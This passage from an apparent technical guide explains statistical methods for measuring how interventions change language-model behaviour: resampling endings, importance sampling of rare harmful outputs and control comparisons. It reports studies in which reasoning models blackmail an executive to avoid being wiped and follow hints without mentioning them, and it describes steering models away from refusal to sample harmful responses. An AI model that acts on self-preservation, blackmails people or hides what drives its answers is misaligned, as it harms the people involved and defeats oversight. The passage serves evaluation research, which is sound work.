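The researcher should also report the supplied text's average log-probability per token under the baseline, alongside the same figure for the model's own responses of similar length. If the model's responses average −0.5 nats per token and the supplied texts average −2.5, a 100-token supplied text has a log-probability 200 nats lower than a typical response of the same length. Values for each token are more informative, because a text may be ordinary except for an opening that the model almost never writes. For a multiple-choice test, the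 equivalent figure is the total probability of the option letters as the first token.

Even with both of these checks, behaviour still needs to be measured directly on a subset of prompts. If about half of the responses show the behaviour, an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points requires roughly 400 rollouts per condition, for example eight on each of 50 prompts. More are needed if the effect varies much between prompts.

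The sampled responses should use the decoding settings that people will use and run until the model stops. Any that reach the token limit should be counted as a separate outcome, not dropped. A researcher comparing several interventions can sample from a few with high, low and middling scores on fixed text. If the sampled results rank these interventions differently, by more than sampling noise would explain, the fixed-text score isn't a reliable way to choose among the rest.

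## Resampling from a partial response

An experimenter can hold a response fixed up to a chosen point and have the model write many endings from there. This examines a single step of the response, as scoring a fixed text can, but also shows how the model would have continued. Sampling whole responses shows how often an intervention changes the outcome, but not which step of a long response made the difference.

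### How it works

1. Take a response that the model wrote and choose a sentence in it, S. The prompt and everything before S form the prefix.
2. For the baseline, sample n endings from the prefix alone, so that the model chooses its own next sentence.
3. For the intervention, sample n endings from the prefix followed by S.
4. Record the outcome of each ending, such as its final answer, and compare the two sets.

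Resampling from a partial response estimates the difference between p(A | prefix, S) and p(A | prefix), where A is the outcome and S is the sentence that follows the prefix. This difference includes the indirect effects of S, because the model writes everything that comes after it. But it applies to one sentence at one point in one response, whereas sampling whole responses averages over all the reasoning the model might have written.

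The endings sampled after one sentence also serve as the baseline for the next, so a response with M sentences needs M + 1 sets of endings instead of 2M. But if a shared set contains too many right answers by luck, the sentence before it will seem to help and the sentence after it will seem to do harm.

The baseline endings may also contain S. Suppose the model writes S, or something equivalent, 80% of the time at this point. It then reaches the right answer in 90% of endings, compared with 40% when it writes anything else. The baseline accuracy is therefore 80%, so S seems to add only 10 points, although writing S instead of something else adds 50. This comparison makes a sentence the model nearly always writes look unimportant, even if the sentence has a large effect.

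### From tokens to sentences

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses token by token. At each position they took every next token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 endings after each one, and weighted the results by the token's probability. In a question about a film actress, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token. At that token the model named Mia Sara instead, and from then on nearly every ending gave her as the answer.

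They used a statistical test to look for such sudden changes. It found at least one in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle and in none of the responses about coin flips. The test also raised false alarms in responses where little changed, so they adjusted its noise setting by hand. As written, their formula weights each sampled ending by its probability. Likely endings already turn up more often in the sample, so this counts probability twice. A plain average would avoid the problem.

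In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at each sentence rather than each token. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one right and one wrong response, averaging 144 sentences, and sampled 100 endings at every sentence.

To stop the baseline from repeating S, they kept only the baseline endings whose first sentence, T, differed from S in meaning. An embedding model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a pair counted as different if its cosine similarity was below 0.8. They called the result counterfactual importance:

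importance(S) = KL( p(A | prefix, T unlike S) ‖ p(A | prefix, S) )

The threshold of 0.8 was the median similarity in the data, so about half of all replacements counted as different regardless of how much their meanings varied.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher importance than calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was likely to answer 20, which is wrong, until it suggested converting the number to decimal first. The chance of the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this increase, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

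Bogdan and colleagues also tried keeping the later text fixed. They blocked the model from attending to one sentence and measured how its predictions for the rest of the original response changed. These changes had an average correlation of 0.20 with the effects on later sentences found by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the resampled results partly explains the low correlation, but the methods also differ in that blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling measures its total effect.

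### Why the difference is an effect of the sentence

The causal argument has three premises:

1. The ending depends on the earlier response only through its text, because the model has no other memory of it.
2. Given the prefix, the model draws the next sentence at random, using probabilities it computes from the prefix alone.
3. Both sets of endings start from the same prefix.

Any difference between the sets beyond sampling noise therefore comes from the next sentence. The experiment resembles a randomised trial in which the treatment is assigned by sampling from the model's own probabilities.

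A correlation across whole responses doesn't show that a particular sentence affected the outcome. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that decides whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejects the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier reasoning has already settled the decision.

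The model samples a whole sentence at random, though, and researchers usually want to know the effect of its meaning. "Wait, does the leading zero count?" expresses doubt and also points to a particular mistake. If accuracy rises afterwards, either could be the reason. Filtering for sentences that express doubt doesn't solve this, because those sentences may share other features, such as naming the step that went wrong. The effect also depends on what the model would have written instead. The same sentence has a larger effect where the model would otherwise have made an error than where it would have said something equally useful.

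### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is deleted, the model may state the same idea again a few lines later, which would make the measured effect small even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues addressed this problem in a scenario that Anthropic researchers had devised to test for harmful behaviour. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

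They tested four reasoning models. For each, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

Their resilience score counts how often an idea comes back:

1. Resample the response from the sentence S onwards.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to S.
3. If its similarity is above the threshold, add one to the score and resample again from that sentence.
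4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or at a set maximum.

They then measured importance using only the rollouts from which the idea had disappeared completely:

importance++(S) = KL( p(A | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A | prefix, S) )

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4 rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if the blackmail rate was near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The simpler importance measure was fairly even across all sentence types.

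The second measure weakens the causal argument because it selects endings by what happens after S. Suppose half of all endings contain blackmail, and statements of self-preservation have no effect on this, but the model tends to add one when the response is already going to contain blackmail. The statements appear in 80% of the endings with blackmail and 20% of the others. If an experimenter discards every ending with such a statement, only 20% of the rest contain blackmail. Removing the statement then seems to reduce blackmail from 50% to 20%, a divergence of 0.19 nats, even though the statement has no effect.

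Resampling from the point where the idea returns reduces this bias because it keeps the text before that point. But the measure still excludes endings from which the idea never disappears. This matters most for plans, because an ending that never mentions a plan to blackmail will rarely contain blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. Some of the high scores for planning may therefore be circular. The same bias would probably have exaggerated the effect of self-preservation, so its low score is more convincing.

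The result still applies only to sentences and doesn't establish the model's motives. The model learns about the wipe from the prompt in every rollout, so it could act to preserve itself without saying so. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation occurs.

### Inserting sentences from elsewhere

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point, and on-policy if it could have. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the plan.

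The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' responses, or taken from the same model's responses in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen point and used embeddings to pick those with the intended meaning.

All three off-policy types left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing nearly unchanged on average. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some meanings, eliminated the behaviour. The table compares the 128 characters after each insertion with the 128 before it.

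| Scenario and local effect | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
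| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

These local differences are much smaller than the differences in the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only about 3 percentage points more often than handwritten ones. The model also ignored resampled sentences less often, but mostly because it more often acknowledged them without changing the plan.

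On maths problems, the local pattern partly reversed. Handwritten sentences changed the approach 64.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for resampled ones, and had no effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context.

Resampled and off-policy sentences differ in more than their source. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", objected specifically to the idea before it, while a typical off-policy one, "But I'm not sure", was vague. The model may also be most likely to generate doubts at points where it is already close to changing its conclusion. Sentences from the same model in other contexts had little effect, so the model's style can't explain why resampled sentences had more effect, but a better fit with the preceding text could. Macar and colleagues also had an agent construct insertions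 using the model's log-probabilities, and these too were less effective than resampled ones.

They conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort causal influence. That is right if the goal is to estimate the effect of doubt that arises in the model's own reasoning. But if the goal is to find out whether inserting "But is that ethical?" into every response would prevent blackmail, an effect near zero is the correct answer, and the larger effect of resampled sentences would be misleading.

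### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Researchers can also keep the prefix fixed and change the prompt. Macar and colleagues did this to study hints that influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They sampled 100 responses to each question with the hint and 100 without, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

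They then cut each response after every sentence in turn, placed the opening part after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 endings. The longer the opening part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. They describe this as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices.

Some of that rise would have happened without any hint. Suppose a model answers B to an ordinary question 20% of the time. If a researcher picks one of those B responses and samples new endings from longer and longer opening portions of it, the share of B answers has to climb from 20% to nearly 100%, because the full response ends in B. The paper lacks a comparison with responses that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves rose just as gradually, the shape of the curve would be little evidence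 about the effect of hints. The paper also found that, across all responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. This is better evidence that hints change how the model reasons, because it doesn't depend on choosing responses by their answer.

An experimenter can use three versions of a prompt to separate the prompt's remaining effect from the effect of the text already written. Suppose a model decides whether to fund a project. It says yes 50% of the time with a neutral prompt, 80% with one where the user hopes for a yes, and 20% with one where the user hopes for a no. The experimenter takes responses to the prompt where the user hopes for a yes, keeps the first fifth of each, and has the model continue them under all three prompts. Suppose the model now says yes 70% of the time with the neutral prompt, 75% when the user hopes for a yes, and 65% when the user hopes for a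 no.

The gap between the two hopes has shrunk from 60 points to 10, so the prompt has lost most of its influence. But the prefix now leads to 20 points more yes answers than usual, even under the neutral prompt. The bias has moved into the reasoning, though the 10-point gap alone would suggest that it had faded. A single response may lean towards yes by chance, so the results need to be averaged over many responses and compared with responses to the neutral prompt cut at the same point. The reversed prompt may also contradict something in the prefix, which would make the combination off-policy.

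### Positive divergence without an effect

Two sets of endings drawn from the same distribution rarely contain exactly the same counts. KL divergence can't be negative, so these chance differences always push it above zero. With n endings in each set and k outcomes that are all fairly common, the average divergence when the intervention has no effect is about (k − 1)/n nats.

For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the sum of (p̂ − q̂)²/p over the k outcomes, where p̂ and q̂ are an outcome's observed shares and p is its true share. Each squared difference averages 2p(1 − p)/n, so the sum averages 2(k − 1)/n and the KL divergence averages about (k − 1)/n.

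With two outcomes and 100 endings per side, the average is 0.01 nats, as much as a true change from 50% to 57% would produce. With six common outcomes, it is 0.05 nats. Averaging over many sentences doesn't help, because every score is too high.

Filtering makes the bias larger. If only m baseline endings remain, the average becomes (k − 1)/2 · (1/m + 1/n). With two outcomes, ten remaining baseline endings and 100 endings after S, that is 0.055 nats. Bogdan and colleagues warn that importance scores vary widely when fewer than about ten endings remain, and by this formula the scores are also too high on average. The approximation fails for rare outcomes. If an answer appears among the baseline endings but never after S, the calculated divergence is infinite. Adding a small amount to each count prevents this but changes the bias again.

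Neither *Thought Anchors* nor *Thought Branches* states a correction for this, but the formula can't be applied directly to their figures. The self-preservation scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are well below 0.01, so they can't be plain averages over pairs of 100-ending sets with two common outcomes. Pooled counts, smoothing or outcomes that hardly varied could each explain the low scores.

The bias could still affect comparisons between types of sentence. In *Thought Branches*, ideas that are hard to remove probably left fewer usable endings, which would raise the scores for planning relative to self-preservation. In *Thought Anchors*, calculations had fewer replacements with a different meaning than plans did. The bias should therefore have raised the scores for calculations, but they were lower than those for plans, so the bias can't explain that result.

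For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest solution is to report the difference between the two rates, which has no such bias. For several outcomes, the experimenter can shuffle the endings between the two sets many times, recalculate the divergence each time, and subtract the average of the shuffled values from the original value.

### Choosing by a noisy estimate

Researchers often measure every sentence and then study the ones with the largest effects. When the rate is near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 endings has a standard error of 7 percentage points. In a response with 100 sentences that all had no effect, the five largest apparent increases would average about 14 points, but new endings sampled from those five positions would show an average effect of zero. About five of the 100 sentences would also pass a significance test at the 5% level.

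Macar and colleagues inserted their sentences at the five positions with the highest estimated importance. This choice could have affected the size of the measured effects, but it doesn't explain why resampled sentences did better than handwritten ones at the same kind of position. They also repeated the test at random positions and found a similar pattern.

Sampling noise can also affect which questions are chosen. If a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time with or without the hint, the difference between 100 responses with the hint and 100 without it has a standard error of 5.7 points. About 4% of such questions would pass a 10-point threshold by chance, with an average apparent effect of 12 points. If the researchers had screened 200 questions on which the hint did nothing, about eight would have entered the sample. The transplant experiment used new rollouts, so this didn't inflate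 its measurements, but some of the 40 questions may have had no hint effect to trace.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a list of the largest effects is hard to interpret. They studied a model's interview decisions on eight résumés and generated 500 responses for each résumé and each of four candidate names. They sampled only one ending at each sentence, grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé, and calculated how much each cluster changed the rate of yes answers. This method estimates the average effect of a kind of sentence over many contexts, rather than its effect in one response.

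Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate were among the most encouraging for all eight résumés, with effects of up to 7.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. But "Okay, let's see" was among the most discouraging sentences for two résumés and the most encouraging for a third. "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the most encouraging for four, although the paper describes remarks about overqualification as discouraging. A cluster of 2,000 sentences would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the smaller effects on these lists could be noise.

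Using one half of the endings to choose sentences or questions and the other half to measure them removes the inflation. This split requires no extra sampling, but each half gives a noisier estimate.

### The cost in rollouts

The 20 responses in *Thought Anchors* required about 288,000 rollouts, or 14,400 per response. If the new endings were about as long as the text they replaced, that is roughly 600 million tokens. *Thought Branches* started from 80 responses, so it would need 800,000 rollouts for every hundred sentences in a typical response. *Forking Paths* used about a million tokens per response, which cost around $2, and found nearly as many sudden changes with half the samples or fewer.

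In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to measure how much of the variation in outcome rates between neighbouring positions is sampling noise. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly with the square root of the number of endings sampled from each position, as sampling noise should. With hundreds of endings per position, the outcome rates became smooth, except for sharp changes at a few points. Most of the small rises and falls in experiments with fewer endings were therefore not effects of individual words.

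Researchers can therefore pool endings from neighbouring positions, as long as they stop pooling at each sharp change. With 30 endings at every fourth token, pooling was about as accurate as using 100 unpooled endings. However, it was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest changes, which are usually the ones researchers want to find. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the paper recommends using the estimates without the intervals.

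If the outcome rate has one large change during a response, repeated halving can find it with fewer samples. The experimenter samples endings at the midpoint, checks whether the rate has already changed, and continues in the half that contains the change. For 144 sentences, this requires sampling at about eight positions, or 800 endings instead of 14,400. Halving can miss two changes that cancel each other, and it doesn't suit the gradual shifts in the hint experiment.

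*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, presents AttriCoT, a method that estimates how each part of a response affects the log-probability of later parts without sampling endings. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of parts. AttriCoT needs far less compute than resampling, but it shares the limits of fixed-continuation scoring.

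Resampling needs no log-probabilities, but it does require prefilling, including the model's own reasoning, which rules out Anthropic's recent models.

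## Reweighted samples and rare behaviours

Sampling, whether of whole responses or of endings, can only measure behaviour that appears in the samples. If a behaviour appears in none of n rollouts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, because a behaviour with rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

Suppose an intervention raises the rate of a harmful response from one in a million to one in ten thousand. With 1,000 rollouts per condition, the experimenter would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful responses under either condition, and would then know only that each rate is probably below 0.3%. The experimenter would need about 30,000 rollouts with the intervention to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet a service that answers a million such requests a day would produce about 100 harmful responses a day instead of one.

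Importance sampling can estimate such rates. It draws responses from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and weights them to correct for the difference.

### How reweighting works

1. Draw n responses from some distribution q, called the proposal.
2. Compute each response's probability under q and under the condition of interest, here the intervention.
3. Give each response the weight w(y) = p₁(y | x)/q(y | x).
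4. Multiply each score by its weight and average the results.

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels in the expected value:

Σ q(y | x) · [p₁(y | x)/q(y | x)] · r(x, y) = Σ p₁(y | x) · r(x, y) = S₁(x)

The baseline can serve as the proposal. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time in the baseline and 30% with the intervention. Each baseline "yes" then has a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. If 20 of 100 baseline rollouts are "yes", the weighted rate is 20 × 1.5/100 = 30%. This estimate uses the model with the intervention only to compute probabilities.

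The cancellation requires q to give a positive probability to every response that has a non-zero score and could occur under the intervention. If the proposal's sampler discards an unlikely token that the model sometimes produces under the intervention, responses containing that token never enter the average, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

### Weights on long responses

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences multiply. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

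ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four responses that each have a weight of 1 give an effective sample size of 4. If their weights are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, the sum is the same but the effective sample size is only 1.2, because one response nearly determines the average.

With many samples, the effective sample size is about n divided by the expected squared weight. Suppose the expected squared ratio is 1.02 for each token, regardless of the earlier text. This is a mild change, like moving a choice between two words from 50/50 to 57/43. Over 300 tokens, however, the expected squared weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380, so 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of less than three. A typical rollout has a weight of about 0.05, and the average depends on a few rollouts with very large weights.

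An estimate can be poor even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose the intervention makes a model open 30% of its responses with "Sorry", which the baseline does once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise changes nothing. A sample of 1,000 baseline rollouts will probably contain no "Sorry". Every weight will then be 0.7 and the effective sample size will be 1,000, even though the sample misses 30% of the new behaviour. The problem is detectable here because the average weight is 0.7, when it should be close to 1.

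### Reusing old rollouts

Reweighting estimates the expected score from every wording in the sample, so it does not rely on a single fixed text to represent a behaviour. It can also reuse responses that a judge has already marked. The difference in expected score is the average of (w − 1) · r over the baseline rollouts, where w is a rollout's weight and r is its score. Each rollout needs only one run of the model with the intervention.

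Reweighting is very precise when the weights stay near 1. Suppose half the responses are correct and the weights are unrelated to correctness. The variance per rollout is then half the amount by which the expected squared weight exceeds 1, compared with 0.5 for a fresh, independent pair of rollouts. If the expected squared weight grows by a factor of 1.02 per token, the two variances are equal after about 35 tokens. After 300 tokens, reweighting needs about 380 times as many rollouts as fresh sampling for the same precision. Reweighting therefore suits short answers and very mild interventions. In other cases, sampling again usually takes less compute.

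### Making a rare behaviour common

For a rare behaviour, the proposal should be a model that shows it often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such models by steering chat models away from refusal. They began with ordinary sampling on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and to 74% at least once when they drew 10,000 samples per request.

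To limit the weights, they mixed the steered model's probabilities with the original model's at each token. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. They also switched back to the original model after a set number of tokens, which makes every later ratio 1. If only the first 20 tokens come from the mixture, and each has an expected squared ratio of 1.02, the expected squared weight is about 1.5 however long the response is. Switching back should work well for refusals, because the first few words often determine whether a response is a refusal. It should work less well for behaviour that develops late.

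With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that weighting reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and say that 500 samples can estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But the evidence is weak for responses that rare. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful response on average, and a single occurrence is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.5 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the comparison can't show whether the smallest estimates are right.

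Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If μ is the true probability and N the number of weighted samples, then:

Var(estimate)/μ² = (1/N) · [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h]

Here h is the share of proposal samples that show the behaviour. The term χ² measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the different responses that show it, and is zero if it raised them all by the same factor. If h is 0.5 and χ² is zero, 100 samples give a standard error of 10% of μ, however small μ is. If h is still 0.5 but χ² is 9, the same precision takes 1,900 samples. Ordinary sampling would take 100 million for a one-in-a-million event.

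Their method fine-tunes a copy of the model to show the behaviour and penalises the copy's KL divergence from the original. The penalty grows when the effective sample size drops below a target. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could check independently, mostly the appearance of particular words. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small producing three words in a given order within ten tokens. The sample counts are the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

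| Words, in order | Probability | Ordinary samples | Weighted samples | Total compute of reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more |
| the, was, people | 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times more |
| a, the, king | 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times less |
| the, was, village | 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times less |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times less |

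The sample counts for ordinary sampling are all close to 3 divided by the event's probability, because an estimate this rough needs little more than a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Reweighting always needed fewer samples, but training the proposal took more compute than reweighting saved unless the event was rarer than about one in 10,000.

For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error with 128 weighted samples was about a factor of 15. With this error, we can still tell one in a billion from one in a million, but we could miss a tenfold change in the rate caused by an intervention.

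If the behaviour is the appearance of one particular token, an experimenter can use the easier method that Yang and colleagues used to obtain their reference values. They recorded the token's probability at each position of an ordinary rollout, stopping if the token appeared, and added up these probabilities. The expected total is exactly the probability that the token appears at least once, and every rollout contributes to the estimate even if none contains the token. An experimenter could do this under both conditions without any weights.

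Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample unusual texts without training a proposal. They repeatedly cut a completion at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual values of a score, such as reading difficulty. They then reweight the accepted texts. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it was accurate at moderate rates but found no occurrences of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

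### Rare outputs over random inputs

All these estimates concern one fixed prompt and random decoding. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw the input at random and use greedy decoding, so only the input is random. They estimate the chance that a random input makes a chosen target token the model's most likely next token.

Like other greedy measures, this one can miss a large change. An intervention that raised a token's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 after every input would leave Wu and Hilton's probability at zero.

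Two of their methods search for inputs that trigger the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much each possible token at each position would raise it.
2. Make the tokens with high gradients more likely at their positions.
3. Draw new inputs from the altered distribution and weight each one that triggers the target by its original probability divided by its new one.
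4. Repeat, and average the estimates over all rounds.

This method treats each position separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step, it uses the gradient to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits inputs with a high target logit more often. It averages the weighted results from the steps after an initial period.

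The other two methods extrapolate from activations and don't need to find a triggering input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations, from which it computes the logits.
2. Split each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, giving n² artificial activations.
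4. Report the share of these for which the target has the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then estimates the target's probability from the tail.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as random English words. They used 4.3 billion random inputs per case to measure the targets' probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With 65,536 model runs each, the two search methods did best on average, Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the bell curve barely improved on guessing a constant. Of the two search methods, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

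### Assumed independence and the choice of error measure

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) re-examined these results on the same benchmark. The search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so before applying it they adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

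Quadratic Logit Decomposition never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. Its n² combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Suppose each part is extreme on one input in 1,000, the model outputs the target only when both are extreme, and this never happens on real inputs. The parts are almost uncorrelated and the true probability is zero, but recombining them gives an estimate of one in a million.

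Parulekar and Liu's alternative, GA-AMLS, starts with a population of activations drawn from a fitted distribution. It discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats until the activations produce the target. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round, so twenty rounds that each keep half would give about one in a million. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. It also has the independence problem, because the fitted distribution treats the activation's coordinates as independent, and some of its artificial activations may not correspond to any real text.

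Which method does better depends on how the evaluator penalises errors. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better than GA-AMLS on that measure because it tends to overestimate. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates are about equal, GA-AMLS does better on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties on the two-layer model. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four occurrences, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

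### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

A developer may care more about the worst prompt among millions than about any one prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query in a test set is to produce a behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. For example, if the largest were one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000, the trend would suggest one in 10,000 among 10,000. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

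According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of a fixed, handwritten response instead. This again leaves it uncertain whether one text represents the behaviour. Angell and colleagues used their own weighted estimates. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one that does.

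Their forecasts matched the results on held-out queries. However, the data consisted of 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests, split at random. If they split the rewrites individually, rather than keeping each request's rewrites together, then nearly every held-out query had other rewrites of the same request in the set used to make the forecast. That would make the test easier than forecasting for new requests.

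### Comparing a model before and after a change

Few studies have so far used these methods to measure interventions. Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Yang and colleagues all estimated probabilities for unmodified models. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. But training could also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors, so a different method would have to confirm that the actual probability fell.

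The rewrites that Angell and colleagues studied come closest, since each is a small edit to a prompt. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance, approximately, of giving a harmful response. For the most harmful of the request's 25 rewrites, the estimate was 19%. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner.

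Ordinary sampling could have shown most of this effect. Finding no harmful responses in 10,000 samples of the original would have put its rate below 0.03%, and a few dozen samples of the rewrite would have shown a rate near 19%, at least 600 times higher. Importance sampling is needed to show that the rate was closer to 200,000 times higher, or to compare two conditions when the behaviour is rare in both.

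For two rare conditions, the experimenter could build one proposal from each, q₀ and q₁, draw half the samples from each, and weight every response twice:

w₀ = p₀/(½q₀ + ½q₁)  and  w₁ = p₁/(½q₀ + ½q₁)

Both rates then come from the same responses, so some of the noise should cancel in the comparison. Using only the baseline's proposal is risky. For example, safety training might remove harmful answers that open with "Sure" but leave some that open with a disclaimer. If the steered baseline almost never writes the second kind, the weighted samples would probably miss them, and the training would seem more effective than it was.

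## Controls for the effect of any change at all

Even without sampling noise, a difference between two conditions may not be the effect the experimenter wanted to measure. For example, an experimenter might test whether a model treats men and women differently by changing "he" to "she" in a prompt and comparing the model's exact probabilities before and after. But the edit also changes the input tokens, and rewording a prompt often changes a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. Similarly, a steering vector may add the intended concept, but it also pushes the activations away from their usual values, which can alter the output by itself.

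Statisticians call an intervention a compound treatment when it combines the change of interest with the means of delivering it. More precise measurement doesn't separate the effects of the two, so the experimenter needs a control, a second intervention that disturbs the model about as much but leaves out the change of interest.

### Three comparisons

For a gender swap, the experimenter can compare the original prompt with three others:

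| Compared with the original prompt | What can make the answers differ |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, sampled again | Random token choice |
| A paraphrase that changes as many tokens | Random token choice and wording |
| The prompt with the gender swapped | Random token choice, wording and gender |

If swapping the gender changes more answers than resampling does, the edit had some effect. There is evidence that gender mattered only if the swap also changes more answers than the paraphrase does. Using exact probabilities removes sampling noise from all three comparisons, but not the effect of wording.

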